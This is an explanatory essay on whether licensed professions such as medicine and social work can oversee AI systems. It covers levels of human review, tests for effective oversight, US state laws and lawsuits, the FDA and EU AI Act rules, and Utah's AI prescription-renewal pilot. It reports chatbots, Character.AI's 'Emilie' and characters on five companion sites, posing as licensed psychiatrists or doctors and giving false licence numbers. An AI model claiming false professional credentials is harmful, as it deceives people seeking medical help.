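# Can licensed professions oversee AI systems in use?

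## What would it mean for a licensed profession to oversee AI?

A licensed profession is an occupation that only people holding a state-granted licence may practise, under standards that a public body can enforce. Medicine, pharmacy and psychology are examples, as is schoolteaching in many places. AI systems now do some of the work that these licences cover. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a talk for professional regulators (Sherman, 2026), describes one system that renews existing prescriptions in Utah and another that adjusts patients' insulin doses between visits, within limits that a clinician sets. Professional oversight of AI means that licence holders, or the bodies that regulate them, watch and correct systems like these. The most ambitious version would make a profession a standing oversight body, meaning a permanent body that watches AI systems in use and can make someone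 change or stop them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate work in which designated people monitor a system and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. According to the paper, oversight is effective if it makes harms fewer and less severe. A doctor who happens to notice a wrong answer has done something useful, but it doesn't count as oversight under this definition because nobody assigned her to monitor the system.

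### How a licensed profession works

To join a licensed profession, a person completes a required education, usually passes an examination, and registers with a regulator, which may keep checking their competence for as long as they practise. Haupt's *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019) explains that these requirements exist because clients need knowledge they don't have, and a licence lets them know in advance that the adviser is competent.

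A licence also allows only certain tasks, called its scope of practice. For example, a pharmacist may dispense a blood thinner but in most places may not diagnose the clot it treats. Within that scope, the professional owes a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a patient, client or pupil. Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the level of care a competent member of the profession would give. The profession largely sets that level through its ordinary practice, so the standard can change as practitioners change how they work, including how they use AI.

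When a professional falls short of the profession's standards, the regulator can investigate a complaint and impose sanctions, up to removing the person from the register, and the injured person can sue for damages at the same time. In both proceedings, according to NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, the professional has to justify the decision to experts in the field, and not just to lay people. They also count 229 regulated professions in Ireland, of which 69 must carry insurance against claims for professional failure. All 69 deal with people's health, safety or rights. Estate agents and accountants are included because property is a right. People who develop AI systems can damage the same interests, but they don't need a licence.

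### The board, the association and the employer

Readers often confuse licensing boards with professional associations, partly because of their names. A licensing board is the public body that grants licences, investigates complaints and disciplines members, or advises the agency that does. Some Canadian boards are called colleges. A professional association is a membership body that writes ethical codes and represents the profession, but it cannot grant or revoke a licence.

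In *Your Questions, Answered* (2024), Ontario's regulator of social workers, OCSWSSW, distinguishes its role from that of a professional association. Registration with the regulator is compulsory, and the regulator runs the complaints and discipline process. Joining an association is optional, and members get advocacy, job postings, liability insurance and gym discounts. In *Our regulatory role*, the British Columbia health regulator CHCPBC explains that it answers to the government and the public, while associations answer to their members.

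Licensing boards and professional associations overlap in membership, though. Boards usually include practitioners, and *Board composition*, from the North American association of social work boards (ASWB), acknowledges that practitioners who have been active in a professional association find it very hard to separate the profession's point of view from the public's.

The employer, which is a hospital, clinic or school, hires the professional, sets the workload and usually chooses the software. It can dismiss a pharmacist, but the power to revoke her licence and end her career belongs to the board. The board has no say in which chatbot her clinic buys.

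### Four levels of oversight

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot that advises patients on medication whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot tells her that a short course is fine, although taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

Suppose her clinic runs the chatbot and a pharmacist reads each draft reply before it goes out. The pharmacist sees the warfarin and rewrites the reply, so the patient never sees the error. This is review of every output, in which a person approves each AI output before it takes effect. Engineers often call this human-in-the-loop. Used this way, the chatbot is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient.

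American physicians already have a duty of this kind. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) supports the country's 69 medical and osteopathic boards but does not issue licenses. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that physicians who fail to apply human judgement to any AI output violate their professional duties. A physician who follows an AI recommendation needs her own reason for doing so. Without one, she may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she does not follow the recommendation, she should record why.

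The trouble is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A pharmacist who has read 400 sensible replies this week is poorly prepared to notice a mistake in the 401st. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) warned that over-reliance on AI can lead to misdiagnosis and erode skill.

Before that message arrived, someone at the company that built the chatbot decided how cautious it should be about blood thinners, which questions should send the patient to a human, and how many errors were acceptable at release. A pharmacist employed by the developer could make those decisions. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, argue that social workers should hold such posts, for example as product managers, because these choices determine how a system behaves before any practitioner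 uses it. Professionals rarely hold them now. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools in which clinicians took part in 17, and they conclude that when such projects include clinical experts, teams consult them but make the decisions without them. The closest thing to an established role is England's Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current registration who is accountable for a health IT system's safety documentation. The health service requires both the system's manufacturer and the organisation using it to appoint one.

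With three months of records, a hospital committee might notice that the chatbot goes wrong mainly with patients over 80 who take several drugs. Someone reading replies one at a time would not easily see this. The committee's usual method is review by exception, in which people watch overall performance and examine flagged or sampled cases. Engineers call this human-on-the-loop. Gaube and colleagues sketch how it would work for an AI tool that reads brain scans. A radiology governance committee would limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead would suspend it for the conditions where it fails and report the problem to the vendor. A school could oversee a tutoring program the same way. The committee cannot repair the product, however. As Yoo and colleagues explain, a vendor plans its work around the demands of all its customers, so it may never get to one institution's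 request.

If the patient bleeds and complains, the case can reach the licensing board. The board can ask the pharmacist whether she read the reply and why she let it through, and it can discipline her. But it may not be able to change the chatbot. FSMB holds that medical boards regulate licensed physicians, not tools, and Sherman told regulators that whether they have authority over a tool depends on statute.

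If the same woman instead downloads the chatbot at home and asks the same question, no pharmacist reads the reply and no hospital committee holds the records. Yoo and colleagues say that somebody is responsible for the programme when an organisation runs an AI tool through its own staff, but nobody is when a person downloads an application and uses it alone. The board also has no licence holder to summon, unless the developer employs one. Of the four levels, only professionals inside the company could catch the mistake before it reaches her.

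### The case for professional oversight

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, has long argued that professionals should stand between AI and the people it serves. The first of four rules in Pasquale's *The New Laws of Robotics* is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. Pasquale (2019) gives fuller reasoning in an earlier essay, *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which argues that professional judgement joins facts to values in each case. For example, people may disagree about what counts as a cure in psychotherapy, or about whether a patient with a slight ache should learn to live with it, take a drug or try physical therapy. An algorithm pursues a goal that somebody has already chosen, and in Pasquale's account, choosing that goal is a large part of professional work.

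Professions have also developed their own ethics for such choices. Doctors ask intrusive questions, keep confidences and act for their own patient, sometimes to the disadvantage of others, and lawyers take their client's side. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, observe that most work on AI ethics starts from general principles such as justice and beneficence, which are too broad to settle cases like these. They also think that language models learn some professional ethics from their training text, though perhaps partially and inconsistently. So the professional's advantage is probably in applying these ethics more reliably, and that advantage could shrink.

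Part of the argument from knowledge is already dated. In *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, an interview he and Vaheesan published before the book came out in 2020, Pasquale said that no AI came near the competence of the median teacher. Sherman's slides from August 2026 mention a medical AI tool that scored 100% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Exam questions cover only a small part of medicine, but it gets harder every year to argue for oversight on the grounds that the professional knows more than the machine.

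Pasquale argued more convincingly in the same interview that even if the technology improved, teachers would stand between pupils and educational AI as doctors stand between patients and prescription drugs. Few doctors could design the drugs they prescribe, but they know the patient and are responsible for the choice. However, doctors hold this position because the law requires a prescription, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

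Professionals would also say that their obligations outlast any one employer. Companies cut their AI ethics and trust-and-safety teams sharply in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, and an ethics officer whose standing comes entirely from the company loses it with the job. Yoo and colleagues argue that a social worker's duty to a licensing board survives a change of job. NiFhaolain and colleagues go further and say that statutory professional duties take precedence over duties to the employer. Their model is the in-house solicitor in England and Wales, who must put the wider public interest first when it conflicts with the client's. They expect the law of wrongful dismissal to protect a professional who makes an unpopular decision on these grounds. That seems optimistic, because a company that wants to remove a pharmacist can abolish her post in a reorganisation, and her licence will not prevent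 this. The licence still gives her a reason to refuse an instruction, and her board will hold her to her professional duties.

Licensed professionals also face personal punishment. One who fails badly can lose the right to work, whereas people form corporations partly to limit their own liability, as NiFhaolain and colleagues stress. The threat makes professionals more careful, but this is useful only if they can do something about the danger. Yoo and colleagues relay a warning about social workers and AI documentation tools that uses the term "moral crumple zone". Front-line professionals absorb the blame for outputs they don't control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Threatening the pharmacist's licence will make her read more carefully, but it won't change the setting that made the chatbot's advice on ibuprofen too lax.

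### Codes written for people

These mechanisms all assume a human practitioner. In 2017, four American social work bodies jointly issued 55 technology standards. As Yoo and colleagues read them, all 55 address social workers as users of technology, not as people who build, buy or govern it. Under the profession's code of ethics, for instance, practitioners should protect electronic messages with safeguards such as encryption, but the code has no matching rule for the people who decide what a system encrypts, keeps or shares.

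The licence has the same limitation, since it attaches to a person. In Haupt's account, discipline works on people because they fear the sanction and adjust their conduct, which a machine-learning system is unlikely to do. A regulator could pursue the programmers, but that accomplishes less the more the system's behaviour comes from its training. Haupt would therefore place the duties on the human professional who uses the AI, and require the system itself to be licensed in advance only if it gives advice without supervision.

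That works fairly well as long as a human professional is involved. Sherman sorts AI by how far the human is from the decision. Administrative tools and decision support fit the questions that boards already ask, but with systems that act on their own, Sherman writes, "the existing analysis starts to strain". The FSMB has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group is due to report in April 2027.

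### Five tests for an overseer

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Applying the same five tests to any proposed overseer, whether a pharmacist or a medical board, helps distinguish real control from this illusion. Four tests follow the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for monitoring and intervention. The fifth, independence, comes from the case that professions make for themselves.

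Authority is the power to make someone change or stop the system. The clinic's pharmacist has authority over a single reply, and the hospital committee over the hospital's use of the chatbot, but neither can order the developer to alter the model.

Access to information means that the overseer can see what the system does, how often it fails and when the developer changes it. In Nesta's *Shadow of the smart machine*, Pasquale wrote that doctors should ideally be able to inspect the data that go into their software and restrict where it is used. Vendors revise software continuously, so a committee that studied the chatbot in March may be looking at a different product in June.

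Competence in overseeing AI means being able to recognise a bad output and choose the right response. A licence is evidence of only part of this competence. Haupt points out that a licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. Yoo and colleagues add that a reviewer who does not know how a model was trained and evaluated cannot tell where its harms will concentrate.

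Independence is the freedom to act against the interests of the developer, the employer and the profession itself. Indirect pressure can undermine it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets are enough to spoil a review, even if no one gives an improper order.

Capacity means having enough people, time and money to keep up with the volume of AI activity. A pharmacist who can read 40 chatbot replies a day with care would have to approve 4,000 without reading them properly, whatever her licence allows. The clinic would then have to choose between hiring more pharmacists, checking only a sample of the replies and switching the chatbot off.

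## What powers over AI does the law already give professions?

Authority, the first of the five tests, depends mainly on statute. Legislators have given professions some authority over AI by banning unlicensed practice, reserving certain tasks and titles for licence holders, and relaxing the rules for AI whose output a professional can review. Most bans on unlicensed practice long predate chatbots, and a case in Pennsylvania is testing how broadly one such ban applies.

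### Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot psychiatrist

On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets users create AI characters and talk to them. The board alleges in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) that a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, a "Doctor of psychiatry". He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, Emilie replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.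 By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The board's case rests on the state's Medical Practice Act. Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem* that Pennsylvania didn't need a new AI statute to bring it. The Act makes it unlawful for any person to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a licence. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the prohibition also covers purporting to practise and using a title that implies authority to practise, so the state need not show that Emilie treated anyone. A court can also forbid unlawful practice at the board's request without proof that anyone suffered an injury.

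The board argues that the company, not Emilie, is practising medicine unlawfully, by allowing the character to pose as a licensed doctor. The claim that the company allowed this is probably the weakest part of the case, because users create the platform's characters and nobody at the company chose to issue a false licence number. But the company's own model produced that number, and the company runs the service and sells subscriptions to it.

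The remedy is fairly narrow. The state wants the court to stop the company's chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. Governor Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply during the case. Character Technologies has no medical licence for the board to suspend. If the board wins, the company will have to stop Emilie from claiming to be a psychiatrist, but the board will not gain ongoing authority over how the model talks to people with depression.

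Character Technologies answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that a user who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would carry more weight in a suit for damages, where a patient has to show that the advice caused harm, because the board can act without showing that a patient was deceived. The disclaimer could still matter to whether Emilie held itself out as a doctor, since an actor who plays a doctor on stage does not. But that comparison is weaker if the character gives a licence number when a user asks whether it can really practise in Pennsylvania.

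Character Technologies announced in October that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general set out their conditions for a buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), these include removing characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys. The coalition's notice to the court cited the Pennsylvania action, which was then still an untested allegation. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but US law exempts a government's action to enforce its regulatory powers, so the bankruptcy did not by itself stop the board's action.

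On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the court hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December and completion for about 31 December. The board may therefore soon be suing a company that no longer runs the chatbot. The buyer says it will maintain the platform's safety standards, but the attorneys general had asked for binding terms because a purchaser could reverse voluntary ones.

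The well-publicised lawsuit does not seem to have deterred other companies. A month after the suit, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description that would produce one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The behaviour was easy to produce, but the test doesn't show how often ordinary users meet a fake doctor, because the reporter set up some of the characters himself.

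Licensing boards mostly act on complaints, which is a poor way to find an AI posing as a psychiatrist if its patients are content with it. In February, Pennsylvania's Department of State set up a 12-member task force to look for AI engaged in unlicensed practice, along with a complaint form and a hotline. The department had the governor's backing, and the board supplied the legal power. Even with that help, the state built its first case on one of the more than 18 million characters that users have created on this platform alone.

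### Laws that reserve therapy and professional titles

Several states have written laws specifically for AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these laws restrict what an AI system may do and others restrict only how a company may describe it, so "ban" is too simple a word for them. The difference matters to a therapist who wants to use AI under her own supervision.

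| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | May a professional use AI under supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | The state's professional licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Yes for paperwork and for draft treatment plans that she approves; no for therapeutic conversation with clients |
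| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Presenting AI as capable of mental health care, or offering AI programmed to provide it | The state health division for companies; licensing boards for their own members | Only for administrative work, which she must check |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 (2026) | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | The attorney general, under consumer protection law | The law does not restrict it |
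| California, AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | Titles or phrases that falsely imply care from a licensed person | The licensing board for the profession concerned | The law does not restrict it |

Illinois law lets therapists veto AI recommendations but bars them from using AI for therapeutic conversation, the use that would need the most supervision. A psychologist may approve a treatment plan drafted by software, but she may not let a chatbot hold a therapeutic conversation with her client, even if she reads every message. She also may not use AI to detect the client's emotions. The legislators presumably meant to keep therapy human, but they exempted self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company can therefore offer a "wellness" chatbot with no clinician involved, while a clinician who supervises a therapy chatbot breaks the law.

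Nevada has a similar restriction and extends it to schools, where AI may not take over the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

California's AB 489 has a narrower prohibition but gives professions more power. It lets health licensing boards pursue companies that develop or deploy AI, even though those companies hold no licence, and it treats each use of a forbidden term as a separate violation. The law covers a system's replies as well as its advertising. If Emilie had made the same claims to a Californian this year, the state's medical board could have relied on a statute written for such claims, without having to argue about what counts as practising medicine. The law's weakness is that it restricts only wording, so a developer can rename its "AI doctor" a "health assistant" and delete the false credentials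 without changing the medical advice.

Delaware has gone further on titles with HB 191, a 2026 law that Cooley says bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", from practising medicine and from receiving a licence.

Two larger bills show what legislators might do next. California's SB 903 would stop AI from making therapy-related decisions without a licensed professional's assessment and would ban companies from marketing chatbots as therapists. Providers would also need patients' consent before using AI to record sessions or sort patients by need. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) reported on 6 August that the bill had reached the Assembly's fiscal committee. Associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors supported it. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that it would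 put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county in California is short of behavioural health workers. The objection has some force, since patients will wait longer for care if there are too few reviewers.

New York's S7263 would cover far more than therapy. According to Workplace Privacy Report, the original version made a business liable if its chatbot gave substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice of medicine, psychology, pharmacy, law and many other professions. A developer that merely licensed the technology to that business would not be liable. A disclaimer would be no defence. The Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. According to Dechert, the amendment removed individuals' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Licensing boards would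 in effect define the boundary of each profession, but they would not enforce it.

Attorneys general have stronger powers than most boards. In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against "unsafe" companion chatbot features for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the attorney general can sue a developer under the law and that the penalties may include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. No licensing board has a comparable power over a psychologist's software supplier.

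### Lighter rules for AI that a professional can review

Federal law in the United States takes a different approach, in which the presence of a professional reduces the regulation of the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from this rule through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

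- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

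A program that warns a pharmacist about warfarin and ibuprofen can qualify for this exemption if it shows her the patient's drug list and the guideline behind the warning. A tool that analyses brain scans cannot qualify, because it analyses images, and neither can a chatbot that advises a patient at home, because its recommendation goes to the patient rather than a health professional. Cooley argues that the FDA could already treat some chatbots as devices. The agency judges a product's intended use from its design, marketing and actual behaviour as well as the company's description, and a disclaimer alone does not determine the result. Cooley attributes the FDA's lack of action so far to timing and limited resources.

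The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation generally counted as a device, because of the risk of automation bias. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. It still excludes software for urgent decisions, on the grounds that a doctor in an emergency has no time to examine the reasoning. Guidance does not bind the agency as a statute would, so a later administration could return to the more cautious view.

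To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to give the clinician the means to check a recommendation, but nobody has to confirm that clinicians do the checking. Exempt software also falls outside the FDA's system for reporting device failures. The clinician therefore takes over part of the regulator's job while seeing only her own patients, and she has no way of knowing if the same recommendation failed in 30 other hospitals. Large language models make the fourth condition harder to apply, because a model can produce a fluent explanation with references that a busy doctor may find convincing but that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

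California has a similar but smaller rule. Under AB 3030, in force since 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must add a disclaimer and tell them how to reach a human. If a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first, the clinic can leave both out. Utah has gone further by agreeing to waive some practice rules for AI companies that accept the state's conditions.

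The EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as an extra duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses pupils' learning, AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

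Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the public authority. These duties come closer to real oversight than the American exemption does, because the deployer has to assign someone to watch the system and give that person the power to act.

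But neither article requires a licence, so a hospital could appoint a radiologist, a nurse or a trained engineer as the overseer. The public authorities that supervise the market enforce both articles, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Act gives medical and teaching boards no special role. Article 26 also doesn't require the overseer to be independent of her employer, who may have spent a lot on the system she is supposed to suspend.

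The Act makes one concession for human review. A system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only looks for patterns in decisions people have already made and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's explanation gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The "digital omnibus", an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

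### Disclaimers and the definition of practice

All these laws are hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A company can say that its chatbot does not provide medical advice and avoid professional titles, while the chatbot still answers millions of questions about symptoms. AB 489 would probably not apply to that company, and the Illinois Act may not either if the company never claims to offer therapy.

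The older bans could in principle apply to such a company. Pennsylvania defines medicine as an art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". Read literally, this covers much of what people ask chatbots about, and much of the health advice relatives give each other. Courts are unlikely to read it so broadly, and a board that tried to would be accused of protecting its members' trade. This may be why Pennsylvania chose a case about a chatbot that claimed to hold a licence, which is much easier than one about a system that correctly calls itself an AI and then gives a diagnosis.

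Cooley suggests drawing the line by what a chatbot does, whatever its disclaimer says. A chatbot that offers general tips on stress differs from one that asks about symptoms, proposes a diagnosis and recommends treatment. Cooley also warns that a disclaimer can hurt a company by showing that it knew the law. But the distinction is hard to apply when a chatbot does both in one conversation. For example, a user might ask how to sleep better, mention that he has stopped eating, and ten messages later be discussing antidepressants. New York's S7263A would make the disclaimer irrelevant, but a court would still have to decide when the conversation became professional practice.

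An American arm of the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

### Free speech

Chatbots mostly talk, and the First Amendment limits how American governments regulate speech. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* for a Colorado counsellor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. She treated clients only by talking with them. The majority held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech based on viewpoint, because it let counsellors support a child's gender identity or sexual orientation but forbade them to help change it. The Court told the lower courts to reconsider the case under a much stricter test.

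The ruling weakens the idea that states may control what professionals say simply because they are professionals, but it doesn't abolish licensing. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that doctors from other states obtain a licence before consulting its residents by video. The appeals court found that the rule belonged to a centuries-old tradition of regulating medical practice and did not call for the strictest First Amendment review. So a state has stronger legal authority to decide who may practise than to decide which opinions a practitioner may express.

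Applied to AI, this probably makes title laws the safest, since a false claim to hold a medical licence has little constitutional protection. Bans on AI therapy are more exposed because they restrict conversation itself, though they have the advantage over Colorado's law of excluding the chatbot whatever view it expresses. A rule under which a licensing board told developers what their models may say about a disputed treatment would be the most vulnerable, but this is also the power that would let professions oversee the substance of the advice.

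Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, notes that the judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties then settled, so no court decided the question on a full record.

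The argument affects legislation even without a ruling. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a different New York bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to its application to artistic and expressive content and raised constitutional doubts, after technology trade groups had lobbied against it on similar grounds. S7263A could meet the same resistance, because liability for advice in a dozen or more professions is a heavier burden than a one-line warning.

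### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pass a law overriding many of these state powers, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it has not done so. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. According to Cooley, the order does not pre-empt any state law. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and the White House to draft legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. At the end of October 2026, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump was still warning states not to regulate it.

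Pennsylvania's approach is less exposed to a federal law aimed at state AI rules. Such a law would most obviously threaten statutes that single out AI by name, such as those in Illinois and Nevada. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act applies to anyone who practises medicine, and Congress would have to limit the states' traditional control of licensing to exempt chatbots from it. Some legislators might be willing to do that if they came to see the licence requirement as the main obstacle to cheap medical advice.

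The FDA is a less obvious source of pre-emption. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones, although courts have applied this mainly to devices that went through the agency's full approval process. If the FDA approved an autonomous AI doctor in that way, its maker could argue that a state board cannot set further conditions on how it works. The board would answer that it was regulating the practice of medicine, which Congress has traditionally left to the states.

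## What happened when Utah's medical board objected to AI prescribing?

Utah has waived part of its medical practice law so that an AI system can renew prescriptions. When the state's medical board asked the state to stop the renewals, the state refused the next day and told the board that its role was advisory.

The state could do this because its agreement with the company didn't need the board's signature. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and a company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can ask the office to relax the rule for a limited time. Under the Utah Code (2024), this is done through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the company, the office and the relevant agency. For medicine, the agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which handles doctors' licences and enforces the rules. The Medical Licensing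 Board only advises the division.

### What the state agreed to

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The company, the AI office and the licensing division signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which the state made public on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

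The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all three parties signed even though it is titled a draft. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

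The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally held about 190, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and blood thinners. It must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

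Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor still reviews every renewal, but only after the system has sent it, so a patient may already be taking the drug when the doctor finds a mistake. In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month and study the escalated cases every quarter, which is review by exception. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, though its list of benchmarks sets no minimum rate.

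As long as Doctronic keeps to these terms, the division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to enforce the rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients keep their right to sue.

The promise to the named prescriber matters because every renewal carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this doctor the prescriber of record. She approves renewals either directly or through a protocol that doctors have set for the AI, so in phase three most renewals would carry the name of a doctor who had never seen them. The office says she is accountable and the licensing standards that apply to her are "untouched". The standards may be unchanged, but under the signed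 agreement the division won't enforce them if her only involvement is being named as the prescriber. She loses that protection if she phones the patient to check something, which gives her a small reason not to call.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, explained the pilot at the board's meeting in March 2026. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement, but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier, so there had been time to consult the board. Doctronic's proposal had also promised to share its results with "the state medical board".

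The board also objected on clinical grounds, arguing that each refill calls for a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, a patient can spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits her.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It did not dispute the board's account of when the board learned of the pilot, and it promised to involve the board more in future. But it said that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch and that many of their suggested changes were in the final version. The department thought the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, so it saw no reason to suspend the pilot. A footnote added that, under the state's open-meetings law,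 the board should issue such letters only from public meetings.

The department's argument from phase one addresses only half of the objection. Doctors were checking everything in April, but phase one was meant to lead to a stage in which they no longer did.

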